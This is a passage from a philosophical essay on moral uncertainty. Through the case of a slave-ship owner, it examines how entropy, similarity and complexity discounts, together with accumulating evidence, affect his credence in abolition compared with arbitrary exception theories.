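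An entropy discount separates the two theories only if entropy is measured over many decisions. Abolition then spreads its value over every choice that affects an enslaved person, while the other theory places all its value on one voyage. But if entropy is measured over a single choice in which only one option would free anybody, abolition would score zero, as the lifeguard's duty to rescue a swimmer did.

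A similarity discount would help the abolitionist theory while it was the only one of its kind on his list, though it would help any other lone theory equally. Once abolitionists developed several versions of their view, the discount could count against them.

The complexity penalty does better because it depends on a theory's content. Here the accepted theory is the longer one, since "everyone's welfare counts, except for these people" adds an exception to "everyone's welfare counts". The theory about the ship's name is longer because it has to single out one voyage among thousands.

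This advantage depends on the shipowner's language, though. If the language has a short word for the people whose welfare he already counts, such as "citizens", the two moral theories could be about equally long. If it made the abolitionist theory 10 bits longer than he had allowed for, the penalty would cut his credence in that theory from 1% to about 1 in 100,000, and MEC would let him sail.

Evidence could make up for this. Suppose the shipowner finds ten independent considerations, each three times as likely to strike him as convincing if the captives matter as it would be if they don't. The odds in favour of abolition rise from 1:99 to nearly 600:1. Seven more such considerations would outweigh a ten-bit complexity penalty. Evidence of this kind can't raise his credence in an exception theory relative to the theory it copies, because the two agree about every other case. So the complexity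 penalty and evidence can together separate abolition from an arbitrary exception, as long as abolition starts with some credence and he keeps looking for evidence. The captives on the early voyages would still be harmed before he had enough evidence to change his mind.

But some terrible theories are as general as abolition and need no exceptions. Suppose the shipowner also gives 1% credence to the view that tolerating heretics exposes their neighbours to eternal punishment. This view is partly a claim about facts, but it is short and applies to everybody, and its stakes are enormous. A rule that stops the voyage because of a 1% credence would, by the same reasoning, require him to persecute heretics. Anyone who uses abolition to argue for giving weight to stakes has to explain why this case doesn't count equally against doing so.

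Much depends on whether the shipowner's credences are reasonable. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether MEC should use the credences a person actually has or the ones her evidence supports. The shipowner had a financial interest in believing that captives don't matter, and he could have asked them about it. If his evidence supported a credence above 50% in the theory that counts everyone equally, he should have stayed in port under every rule in the table.
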